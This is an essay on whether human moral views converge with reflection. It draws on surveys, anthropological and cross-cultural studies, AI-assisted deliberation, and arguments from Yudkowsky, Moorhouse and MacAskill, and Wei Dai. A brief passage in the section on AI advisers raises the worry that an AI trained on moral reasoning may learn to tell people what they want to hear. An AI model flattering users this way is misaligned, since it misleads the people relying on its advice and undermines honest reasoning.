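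Carini treats this result as the verdict of people who have thought hard about the question. That may be partly right, but people who already suspect that there are moral truths may also be more likely to take up philosophy, and a single survey cannot separate this effect from the effect of reflection. More than a third of the philosophers did not favour realism, so years of professional argument have not produced anything close to agreement. The survey question is also about the nature of morality, and two realists who agree that there is a truth about eating meat can still disagree about what it is.

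### Agreement that a machine drafted

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried using language models to help groups find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a social or political question. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticised the most promising statement, and the system revised it.

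In the experiment, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Many people changed their own views, and the groups ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that the first drafts gave minority opinions weight about in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised drafts gave them more. They think the main benefit is that the system saves time and can serve many groups, not that it mediates better than a person.

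People can endorse the same statement without sharing values. Jane and Eric could both sign a statement that farms should avoid unnecessary suffering, even if she thinks all meat-eating causes unnecessary suffering and he is thinking only of the worst sheds. The change in people's own views is better evidence of convergence, but a system that searches for statements people will endorse could change their views without giving them a new reason. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two related criticisms from 2025. Volpe argues that aiming at consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion Habermas had in mind, and Palomo Hernández argues that a designer who chooses what the system should maximise has already chosen what deliberation is for.

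Follow-up work has mostly concerned how people might use such systems. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They did not see any AI output, so they might feel differently after trying it. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read and reply. This could make agreements easier to reach, but a representative can change its position without any change in the values of the person it represents.

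### A study that would tell more

None of this evidence can establish or refute the claim that ideally informed people would agree. After a weekend in Dallas, the parties were still more than two points apart on bonds for newborns. Someone who expects convergence can say that they needed more time, while someone who doubts it can attribute the agreement they did reach to growing up in the same country and reading the same briefing. The Riverside students also shared a campus and much of their culture, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they would agree with people who grew up with a code of honour. Continued disagreement among them might only mean that an hour was too short.

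A more informative study would recruit several thousand people from perhaps six countries with very different religions, family customs and levels of wealth. It would ask about matters that divide them, such as punishment, meat and what adults owe their parents. It would also ask what they believe about the relevant facts, and whether their moral view would change if those facts were different. Researchers would then assign each person at random to one of four groups:

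- people who only answer the surveys;
- people who study facts and arguments alone;
- people who study the same material and discuss it with people from other countries;
- people who meet just as often to discuss something unrelated, such as films.

Opposing teams would write the material, and each person would receive the arguments in a random order. Researchers would collect private answers every year for ten years, along with some record of conduct, such as donations. The main measure would be the distance between people who had started far apart, since an average can move without anyone coming closer. The researchers would publish their interpretations in advance, so that neither side could explain away an unwelcome result:

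| Result | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| People who studied alone in different countries come to share views and keep them | Some support for idealised convergence |
| Each discussion group agrees, but different groups agree on different views | Conformity within groups |
| Final views depend on the order of the arguments | Path dependence |
| People agree about the facts but remain as far apart on the moral questions | Different basic values |
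| People who only discussed films come just as close together | The effect of company, not of argument |

The researchers should also vary how much people study. Suppose two groups start four points apart on a ten-point scale. If the gap is three points after ten hours of study, two after a hundred and one after a thousand, we could reasonably expect more study to narrow it further. If the gap is two points after ten hours and still two after a thousand, more study would probably not close it, though an argument nobody had yet thought of might.

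## Moral agreement across societies and over time

Anthropologists and pollsters have recorded what people in far more than six countries praise and condemn, though nobody asked those people to study the arguments first. These records can show how much people already agree and whether that agreement is growing, but not what ideal reflection would lead to.

### Seven values in sixty societies

The English philosopher John Locke thought that for almost any moral rule, some society rejects it. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for rules that no society rejects. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, in which people can all do better by working together or by settling their conflicts with little harm. They used game theory, the mathematical study of such problems, to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted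 people everywhere would consider good. A single society that considered any of them bad would count against the theory.

They searched the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' reports, for paragraphs about morals in 60 societies from all parts of the world. At least one trained anthropologist had lived in each society for more than a year. The searches found 3,460 paragraphs, from works published between 1704 and 2009. Curry and Mullins read them all and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

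Of the 962 moral judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one anthropologist reported that people admired open stealing because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs reported that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies in which reports showed approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting other people's property | 90% |
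| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% |

The lower figures do not mean that the other societies disapproved. The anthropologists had not set out to test this theory, and more of the seven values turned up in societies on which the archive held more material. Fair division is rare partly because the readers counted it only when it settled or prevented a dispute. The third reader had at first also counted ordinary sharing, which many of the reports praised. Overall, the readers' first judgments agreed only moderately (0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed any approval or disapproval, never about which of the two it expressed. Later computer counts of moral words in the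 same archive also found most of the seven values in most societies.

This is good evidence against Locke, but it is weaker evidence of shared values than it might seem from the score of 961 to 1, because the categories were very broad. Taking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises both counted as reciprocity, so a clan that admired revenge and a clan that admired forgiveness would appear to agree. A rule against theft counted even if it protected only members of the group. Societies also differed over who could own what, and some allowed slavery, so a planter who wanted his runaway slaves returned and a Quaker who refused to steal would both count as approving of respect for property.

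The study also could not measure how people rank these values. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, and that the duty to take revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to keeping the peace in others. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example of different rankings within Confucianism. Confucius and the later thinker Xunzi both thought that family and justice mattered, but Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right and not his father.

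People can also interpret a shared value to suit themselves. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn money. Although both would count as believers in fairness, the player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money according to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

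People in different societies may agree precisely on a moral judgment and still be mistaken. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022) reports that people in Seoul and Los Angeles judged a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if someone in authority approved of it. Earlier studies had found the same tendency in other Western societies and in several small-scale ones. The tendency may be universal, but few people would argue, on reflection, that a beating matters less because it happened abroad.

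### Honour in the American South

The best-known evidence of deep moral difference comes from within one country. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied why white men in the American South were more likely than those elsewhere to kill someone in an argument, but no more likely to kill during a robbery. *As a Matter of Fact* (Doris and Stich 2012) describes two of Nisbett and Cohen's experiments.

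In the first, hundreds of employers received a letter from a fictitious 27-year-old job applicant with one conviction. In some letters, he had killed a man in a fight. The victim had announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at him, and challenged him to step outside. In the other letters, the applicant had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than Northern employers were, but the two groups treated the thief alike. One Southern employer called the killing "just an unfortunate incident" and invited the applicant to visit.

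In the second experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan gave saliva samples before and after an actor bumped into them in a corridor and swore at them. Levels of testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol rose sharply in the Southerners and much less in the Northerners.

Nisbett and Cohen trace the code of honour in the South to early white settlers, many of whom came from herding families in remote parts of Britain. Cattle are easier to steal than fields, and where there are no police, a man protects his herd by being known to retaliate. They think the code persisted after herding declined. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects this explanation and treats honour as a set of rules for competing over prestige, which would make it even less like liberal morality.

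Doris and Stich argue that the usual ways of explaining away moral disagreement do not work here. Bias seems unlikely, since a Southern employer gains nothing by excusing a stranger and would presumably excuse anyone else in the same position. So does ignorance of the facts, because Northerners and Southerners agree about what happened in the bar and that it was an insult. There is also no evidence that Southerners reason worse. Doris and Stich tentatively conclude that the disagreement might survive ideal reflection. If it would, disagreements between societies with much less in common probably would too.

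But the experiments may not have measured a disagreement about right and wrong. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick 2014) reports an objection by Brian Leiter and others that Southerners may only be more willing to forgive violence. The friendly letter fits this objection, since people normally forgive what they think was wrong. Hormone levels show that a student was upset, but not that he thought hitting the actor would be justified. Nisbett and Cohen's surveys are better evidence of moral disagreement, because white Southerners were more likely to call violence "extremely justified" after an insult and to think less of a man who did nothing.

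Doris and Stich may also have dismissed factual disagreement too quickly. Two people can agree about what happened in the bar but disagree about what would have happened next. If a Southerner expects a man who ignores one insult to suffer many more, and a Northerner expects everyone to forget about it within days, they could share the same values. Doris and Stich accept that Southerners might change their minds if they vividly understood how much violence the code causes, but they point out that some people prefer death to dishonour. Nobody seems to have asked the employers whether they would change their minds or still support the code.

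Fitzpatrick proposes a different defusing explanation. Most moral judgments are fast, automatic reactions that people absorb while growing up, and few people have tested theirs against general principles. If the employers had not tried to reach reflective equilibrium, their disagreement is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. This is a fair point, but it explains only why people have not reached agreement yet. In Freivogel's simulations, agents who started from different points and reflected without mistakes usually reached different equilibria. Tersman also notes that descriptions of the method of reflective equilibrium are so vague that it may be hard to tell whether anyone has applied it competently.

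### Framing an innocent man

Fitzpatrick also describes an unpublished study by Peng and colleagues, which Doris and the philosopher Alexandra Plakias used to make the same argument in 2008. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, there will be riots and many people will die. They do not know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

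Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, so ignorance of these facts does not explain the difference. Fitzpatrick thinks the Chinese students' answer shows some concern for the innocent man, since they thought somebody was to blame for what happened to him. Perhaps both groups valued individual liberty and social peace, and differed only over how to weigh one against the other. That disagreement would be smaller than it first appears, although it would still determine whether the man goes to prison.

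Other studies have found differences in whether people care what a wrongdoer intended. Tersman mentions a study by Barrett and colleagues (2016) that compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. People in all ten made some allowance for intentions or excuses, but the societies varied greatly in how much they made and for which kinds of wrong.

A defusing explanation could account for part of this. In a village where nobody can prove what a neighbour intended, it may be fairest to judge everyone by the damage, much as a court will fine a speeding driver without asking whether he misread his speedometer. People used to such a rule might still apply it to a story in which the intention is obvious. But some of them may think that the damage matters more than the intention. Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1950s, concluded that some of their basic moral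 attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways that no difference in factual belief could explain.

A realist can accept that some of these differences are basic. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* argues that principles of honour have had lasting appeal and are morally plausible in certain settings, and that this supports pluralism rather than anti-realism. On this view, more than one set of values is sound, so reflective people need not all end up with the same one.

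### Whether countries have moved closer together

Many social scientists expected economic development to make countries' values more alike. In the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's version, people who grow up poor and insecure value obedience and tradition, while people who grow up rich and safe care more about choosing how to live. The main evidence has come from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. *Convergence and Compromise* cites the survey as showing a general shift away from traditional and "survival" values as countries industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work.

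A shift in one direction does not necessarily bring countries together. By 2022 the survey had completed seven rounds, and 76 countries had taken part at least twice. Of 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, 27 divided the countries more as time went on. The spread between countries' average answers rose by 61% on whether euthanasia can be justified and by 141% on whether homosexuality can be. Four examples show how this happened:

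| | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: obedience is an important quality in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan: obedience is an important quality in children | 32% | 49% |
| Canada: homosexuality is justifiable (from 0, never, to 1, always) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong: homosexuality is justifiable (from 0, never, to 1, always) | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Australians and Pakistanis moved in opposite directions. Canadians and Hong Kongers moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Income does not explain the wider gap, because average income in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 by 2020.

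A defender of the modernisation theory could say that Hong Kong is a few decades behind, and that the gap between two countries grows until the later one starts to change. The divergence has also slowed since about the fifth round, as this account would predict. But on the questions that divided countries most, average answers across Asia and Africa have hardly moved, which suggests that many countries have not started to change. Wealth is associated with unusual values in Europe, but not detectably in Asia.

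Neighbouring countries' values have become more alike. In the first survey round, geographical closeness was only weakly related to similarity in values, but by the seventh the relationship was about twice as strong. Countries with similar religions also tend to have similar values, even after allowing for wealth and location.

These findings don't rule out a longer trend towards agreement. Forty years is a short time, and the questions that divided countries most were mainly about sex, marriage, death and raising children. None of the 40 questions was about slavery. Countries could have come to agree about slavery over two centuries while moving apart on divorce over the last four decades.

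### Three explanations of liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer bases an argument for moral realism on the longer trend towards liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of each individual, and opposing needless coercion and violence. He argues that liberal values have spread too quickly for biological evolution to be the cause, and that a purely cultural explanation would need an implausible series of coincidences, since so many cultures changed in the same direction. He thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised that liberalism is true. *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan, 2021) sets out Huemer's argument and a reply by Nathan Cofnas, then defends a third view.

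Cofnas thinks self-interest and sympathy can explain the same trend without assuming that anyone detects moral truths. On his account, dominant males ruled early human groups until hunter-gatherers overthrew them and established fairly equal relations, at least among men. Farming brought hierarchy back, and the hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed the others. But most people in a hierarchy are not at the top and dislike being abused, so they keep pressing for better treatment. As societies become richer and better at suppressing violence, people also find it easier to sympathise with strangers, which makes these societies still more liberal.

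Cofnas argues that if realists and anti-realists should both expect liberal values to spread, the fact that they spread supports neither view. He does not claim to have refuted realism. The argument seems right as long as his history is about as plausible as Huemer's, and it works best against realists who think moral facts are separate from all natural facts. Naturalists such as Railton can accept most of his history, because they identify what is right partly with what serves people's interests, and Railton also thought that neglected interests create pressure for reform.

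Arvan defends a view that goes further in this direction. He thinks moral truths are truths about what best serves each person's own ends in the long run. Slaves are better off free, and because oppressed people tend to rebel eventually, their rulers often do better by giving way. Other philosophers have offered more specific reasons why self-interest should favour liberal rules:

- David Gauthier argues that people who compete for scarce goods do better under an agreement, and that others will freely accept only fair terms.
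- Arvan himself argues that nobody can know what the future holds, and that people who lie, steal or kill so often bring disaster on themselves that a prudent person will not take the risk.
- Peter Vanderschraaf has studied models in which people bargain repeatedly and learn from experience. The customs they settle on cluster around equal division.

Arvan says these theories can be tested because each describes a different mechanism, which we can look for in the history of real reforms. He compares this to how observations of moving bodies support the theory of gravity.

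Such a test would mainly be a test of psychology. Suppose historians found that rulers freed their serfs whenever rebellions became too damaging. Cofnas would expect this as much as Arvan would, but would deny that it is evidence of what is right. They disagree about whether long-term self-interest *is* morality, and historical findings like this could not settle that. Arvan also admits that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression all their lives. If so, it is unclear on his theory whether they did anything wrong. His view is not strictly realist, because it makes moral truth depend on what people want. It is closer to Humean constructivism.

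### Accident, wealth and conformity

*Convergence and Compromise* adds three explanations of why moral views have become more liberal. The first is historical accident. If China had industrialised first, or Germany had won the Second World War, different values might have spread, and people might now regard that as progress. The second is that liberal and egalitarian values suit industrial and post-industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically. The third is pressure to conform, which has grown with trade and the danger of war.

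Some moral changes are clear cases of conformity. The Mormon Church defended polygamy as a religious practice until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against new plural marriages, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain pressed many other countries to give up the slave trade, and Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing a war. These cases weaken Huemer's claim about coincidences. There is much less to explain if one country gave up a practice and pressured nineteen others to follow than if all twenty gave it up independently, which would call for a common explanation, and moral truth might be one.

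The essay also questions how much progress there has been. People judge the past by modern values, so history will naturally look to them like progress towards the right values. They may also overlook ways the world has become worse, even by their own standards. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many more people are in prison. Some examples depend on a more controversial standard. Total utilitarians, who want the world to contain as much happiness as possible, may regret that families became smaller. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States might now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive.

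More than one of these explanations could be correct, since different changes may have had different causes. But each leads us to expect something that the others do not:

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People discover moral truths (Huemer) | Well-informed societies reach the same values even if they have little contact and nothing to gain | Hard to test, because few societies have changed without outside influence |
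| Self-interest and sympathy (Cofnas) | Safety and comfort come first, and concern then spreads even to weak groups, if they are easy to pity | Fits concern for dogs better than concern for pigs |
| Enlightened self-interest (Arvan) | Reform comes when oppression becomes costly to the rulers, whether or not they feel any sympathy | Fits many revolts and strikes, but not reforms that help people who pose no threat |
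| Historical accident | Values follow whichever power happens to dominate, and would have been different under another | Nobody can rerun history, but lasting differences between regions and religions fit |
| Economic conditions | Countries at the same stage of development reach the same values, whatever their history | Rich countries do tend to resemble each other, but Canada and Hong Kong moved apart |
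| Pressure to conform | Values change after conquest, threats or new trade, and public statements change before private beliefs | Fits the Mormons, and perhaps the growing similarity of neighbouring countries |

Attitudes to homosexuality are a useful test of explanations for moral change. Most Canadians who came to accept it had nothing to gain and faced no threat of revolt, so enlightened self-interest explains little. Sympathy explains more, since many of them had a gay friend or relative. But people in Pakistan also have gay relatives, even if they don't know it, and whether those relatives felt safe enough to tell them probably depended on wealth, law and religion. Huemer could say that Canadians were in a better position to see the truth, but he would need evidence of this other than their agreement with him.

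Animals provide another test, because they cannot rebel, trade or threaten anyone. The treatment of pigs became much worse in the same century in which liberal values spread fastest. If people were steadily discovering moral truths, and the suffering of pigs matters, we might expect the treatment of pigs to have improved along with the treatment of people. Huemer could reply that people discover some truths later than others, especially those that would make their food more expensive. That may be correct, but it would mean that self-interest strongly influences which moral truths people discover.

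## Whether longer reflection in the future would bring agreement

If some moral truths take a long time to discover, people may only need more time to agree. Humanity could last for thousands or millions of years, and later generations may have much better help with their thinking than anyone has had so far.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue against this hope, but first they explain its appeal. If much moral disagreement comes from factual ignorance and bad reasoning, AI advisers could help remove both, and they might also reason about ethics better than people. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Nick Bostrom's speculation that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. An advanced AI could run billions of simulations for one person, each showing what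 she would think after millions of years of reflection.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

An early plan for a very powerful AI relied on people's wishes agreeing after reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), beginning with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's *volition*, which is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed that the AI should similarly work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

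An extrapolated wish may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread, or contradict itself, which he calls muddle. It may also be so distant from a person's present outlook that she could not understand it. Any of these would make the AI more cautious. A strong, clear wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%, so agreement would not have to be unanimous. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, Yudkowsky would let the AI stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but he would not let it fill people's lives with cheesecake.

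Yudkowsky hoped for agreement but did not assume it. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to find. The AI was to leave people's options open where their wishes diverged, and to shut down safely if the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. He also accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and he was content with any that made "a Nice Place to Live".

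That condition adds a standard beyond agreement. Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might be kind after extrapolation, and that the rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. He refused to have the programmers forbid this in advance, because they would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. Instead, he suggested a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the system off, but could not change the outcome. The judge would have only today's values to go by, so a wise but unfamiliar outcome might look as bad as a cruel one.

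Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes the way they would want it to. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that preferences about one's own preferences are values too, so people may disagree about them just as much.

### The random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether there would be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", meaning that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it. These people must also care about the good whatever it turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, and would keep doing so even if she learned that something else mattered more, does not care about the good in this way.

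The standard is high because Moorhouse and MacAskill ask about a "mostly great" future, one with most of the value that people could achieve. They think very few futures qualify. People might still reach one, just as engineers built planes even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. But people would need to agree on which futures qualify and aim for one of them.

People's agreement today is weak evidence that longer reflection would bring their values together. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life good, and someone who thinks that a good life means getting what you want would both cure malaria. But if they could redesign people's lives completely, the hedonist might aim for a state of uniform bliss, which the other might consider almost worthless because it would leave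 hardly any wishes to satisfy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still close together whichever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, they model reflection as a random walk on a plane. A view's expected distance from its starting point grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between two views is √2 times that.

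This depends on whether anything pulls people's views together. Suppose each step moves a view one unit in a random direction. The last column of the table adds a weak pull, which moves each view a tenth of the way towards one shared point before each random step. Distances are root mean squares, a kind of average.

| Steps of reflection | Distance from the start, no pull | Distance between two people, no pull | Distance between two people, weak pull |
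|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 141 | 3.2 |

If good arguments don't pull people in any particular direction, the two people in the random walk drift apart forever. Even a weak pull toward the same views would keep them fairly close, though never in exact agreement. The random walk therefore shows that agreement today does not guarantee agreement later, but it cannot show that people will diverge, because it assumes there is no such pull. Moorhouse and MacAskill need a separate reason to doubt that the pull exists.

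### Why advisers may not be enough

Better advisers would move people toward agreement only if people wanted that guidance. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out their plans rather than whether the plans are wrong. Someone with an AI adviser might similarly tell it to take her religion for granted, or she might listen to its advice and then ignore it. For example, if she were choosing a birthday present for her husband and suspected that, after countless years of reflection, she would no longer think his interests deserved special weight, she would probably still buy the present.

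The advice might also be too hard to understand. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon.

Moorhouse added, while answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, that training an AI in a skill is easier when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers to learn from. Moral reasoning has few, because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI might therefore learn to tell people what they want to hear. This could make people more confident without making them agree, since Jane and Eric, for example, want to hear different things about meat.

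### A dilemma for realists and anti-realists

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, people have something to converge on, but they may not care about it. If moral realism is false, what people ought to do may be closer to what they already want, but different people have less reason to converge.

If moral realism is true, the moral truth would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may avoid learning truths that would demand sacrifices of them, as they may avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. People might then all accept the truth without changing how they act. The lessons at Riverside are consistent with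 this possibility, since many more students came to think that factory-farmed meat is unethical but hardly any gave up meat.

Greater wealth may not bring people much closer to agreement, because those with more than they need may not spend the surplus on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away only around $50 billion a year. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more and more galaxies as collector's items.

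The claim that the truth is alien is the weakest part of this side of the argument. It is plausible for truths about the best use of distant galaxies, but less so for truths about cruelty or slavery. Finding the truth is also a problem. *The Specification Trap* points out that realists disagree radically about which moral claims are true, and argues that realism provides no method for deriving correct values from data about human behaviour.

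Among anti-realist views, Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own preferences. In more sophisticated versions, what is good depends on what she would prefer after some idealising process. If one such process were objectively correct, it might lead everyone to the same preferences. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything of this kind is objectively correct. If each person instead reflects in the way she prefers, nothing seems to ensure that they will end up with the same preferences.

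This argument works against only some anti-realists. Moorhouse and MacAskill would also have to show that Korsgaard's argument for shared principles fails, or that her principles leave too much undecided.

### What two utilitarians could still disagree about

There is a good case that general principles leave many "free parameters", which are settings that a theory needs but does not fix. For example, if Jane and Eric both became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, they would still have to decide which brains or computers produce pleasure most efficiently, and which pleasures are best, including kinds that nobody has yet felt.

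For example, suppose the same amount of energy could support either 1,000 simple minds in steady contentment or ten complex minds with far richer experiences. Jane thinks one complex mind's pleasure is worth as much as that of twenty simple minds, while Eric thinks it is worth as much as that of a thousand.

| Use of the energy | Value according to Jane | Value according to Eric |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simple minds | 1,000 (100% of the best) | 1,000 (10% of the best) |
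| 10 complex minds | 200 (20% of the best) | 10,000 (100% of the best) |
| Half the energy for each | 600 (60% of the best) | 5,500 (55% of the best) |

Jane and Eric agree about the nature of value and about every fact about these minds, yet each thinks the other's ideal future would waste most of what was possible. Actual utilitarians would face many such choices at once.

Jane and Eric might not be able to settle the matter by having the experiences and comparing them, because pleasures may have nothing in common to measure. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Parfit, who compared satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no "distinctive common quality". They also question the suggestion that everyone could converge on whatever experiences most attract the minds that have them. They argue that people often value experiences that don't attract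 them in this way, or that would repel them in other contexts, such as intense exercise and sad films.

People can also differ in how they reflect, such as in how far they move from their original views and how much weight they give to simplicity. A difference of this kind was enough to make the two agents in the trolley example disagree.

These arguments give strong reasons to doubt that people would agree on the exact best future, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they would agree on ordinary moral questions. Jane and Eric could both conclude that keeping pigs in crowded sheds is wrong long before they had to decide how to value a kind of mind that does not exist. People might come to agree on what to avoid and still disagree about what would be best.

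Moorhouse and MacAskill think that very little convergence and very broad convergence are both more plausible than what many people expect, which is that humans will converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to one precise view. Whatever did so would have to be something like the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, which should affect aliens and AIs too. They recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence is possible, because more is at stake if it is, though the higher stakes are not evidence that it will happen.

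They are more hopeful about compromise. If most people wanted a comfortable version of ordinary life and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But Jane and Eric want the same energy for different purposes, so in the table an even split gives each of them only a little more than half. People could also threaten to do things like mistreat animals unless someone who cares about animals pays them. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1% to 5–10% of what it could be.

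One reader in the discussion thread doubted that people should aim for the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching it to sailing to a small island. The reader preferred to think of society as the ship and improve it so that it reliably moves towards better waters. This would require less agreement, since the crew could agree to repair a leak without agreeing on a destination. But they would eventually have to choose a direction. Moorhouse described one such choice. Some people want the future to remain recognisably human, while others think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge.

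### Whether mistaken values correct themselves

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asks whether human values have a wide basin of attraction, so that people who start with somewhat mistaken values would still reach the right ones. Such a basin is like a bowl, where a marble released anywhere inside ends up at the bottom, but one released outside the rim rolls away.

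Dai was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued that an AI built to help its overseers correct it would improve even if it began with a slightly wrong idea of what they wanted. Dai pointed out that the overseers might be wrong about their own values. They might give too much weight to a current ideology, or reward moral certainty and punish dissent, which would make other mistakes harder to correct. They might also unintentionally damage their judgment through new experiences or changes to their own minds. If only small errors in values tend to get corrected, an AI that faithfully helps such people could make their mistakes permanent.

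One reply was that people may be able to recover from large errors of some kinds but only small errors of others. People who are wrong about a particular issue can recover if they have good general habits of learning, because those habits also help them find faults in the habits themselves. But people who have lost interest in counterarguments may never recover. This seems right, and it suggests that how people reflect matters more than how close their present opinions are to the truth.

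Another commenter wondered whether people and their AIs might reach any of several stable outcomes through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. In one outcome, everybody might be content to sit with an electrode in the pleasure centre of the brain. We would object, but our descendants might not, and if they were much wiser than we are, we might have failed to understand their choice. The commenter proposed checking whether our descendants could still survive as hunter-gatherers. This test would rule out the electrode outcome, but a clan of capable hunters who murdered their neighbours would pass it.

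If several outcomes were acceptable to everyone, people could choose one. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* considers this option because shared moral rules would make it much easier to co-ordinate. People would then agree because they had decided to, not because reflection had ruled out every alternative.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question about moral realism with the question of how far people's values converge as their concepts improve. People once explained disease by curses and now explain it by bacteria, and similar changes can affect values. An egoist who comes to believe, as Parfit did, that being the same person over time is a matter of degree may start to care about people who are only partly him, which would bring his values closer to a utilitarian's. But better concepts can also divide people. Two people who oppose all coercion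 might come to see the mind as a collection of competing parts. One might then object to using guilt to force herself to work, while the other still objects only to coercing other people.

This lets people investigate a very abstract dispute case by case. But the answer depends on which ways of carrying an old value into new concepts count as reasonable. A man who no longer believes in souls but insists on valuing them seems unreasonable. It is less clear that either opponent of coercion has made a mistake, and the more such choices count as reasonable, the less people's values will converge.

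### Planning for disagreement

Some researchers think planning for convergence is a mistake. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would end up with the same values. They name Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example of work that relies on this axiom, although he took the possibility of failure seriously enough to plan for a safe shutdown.

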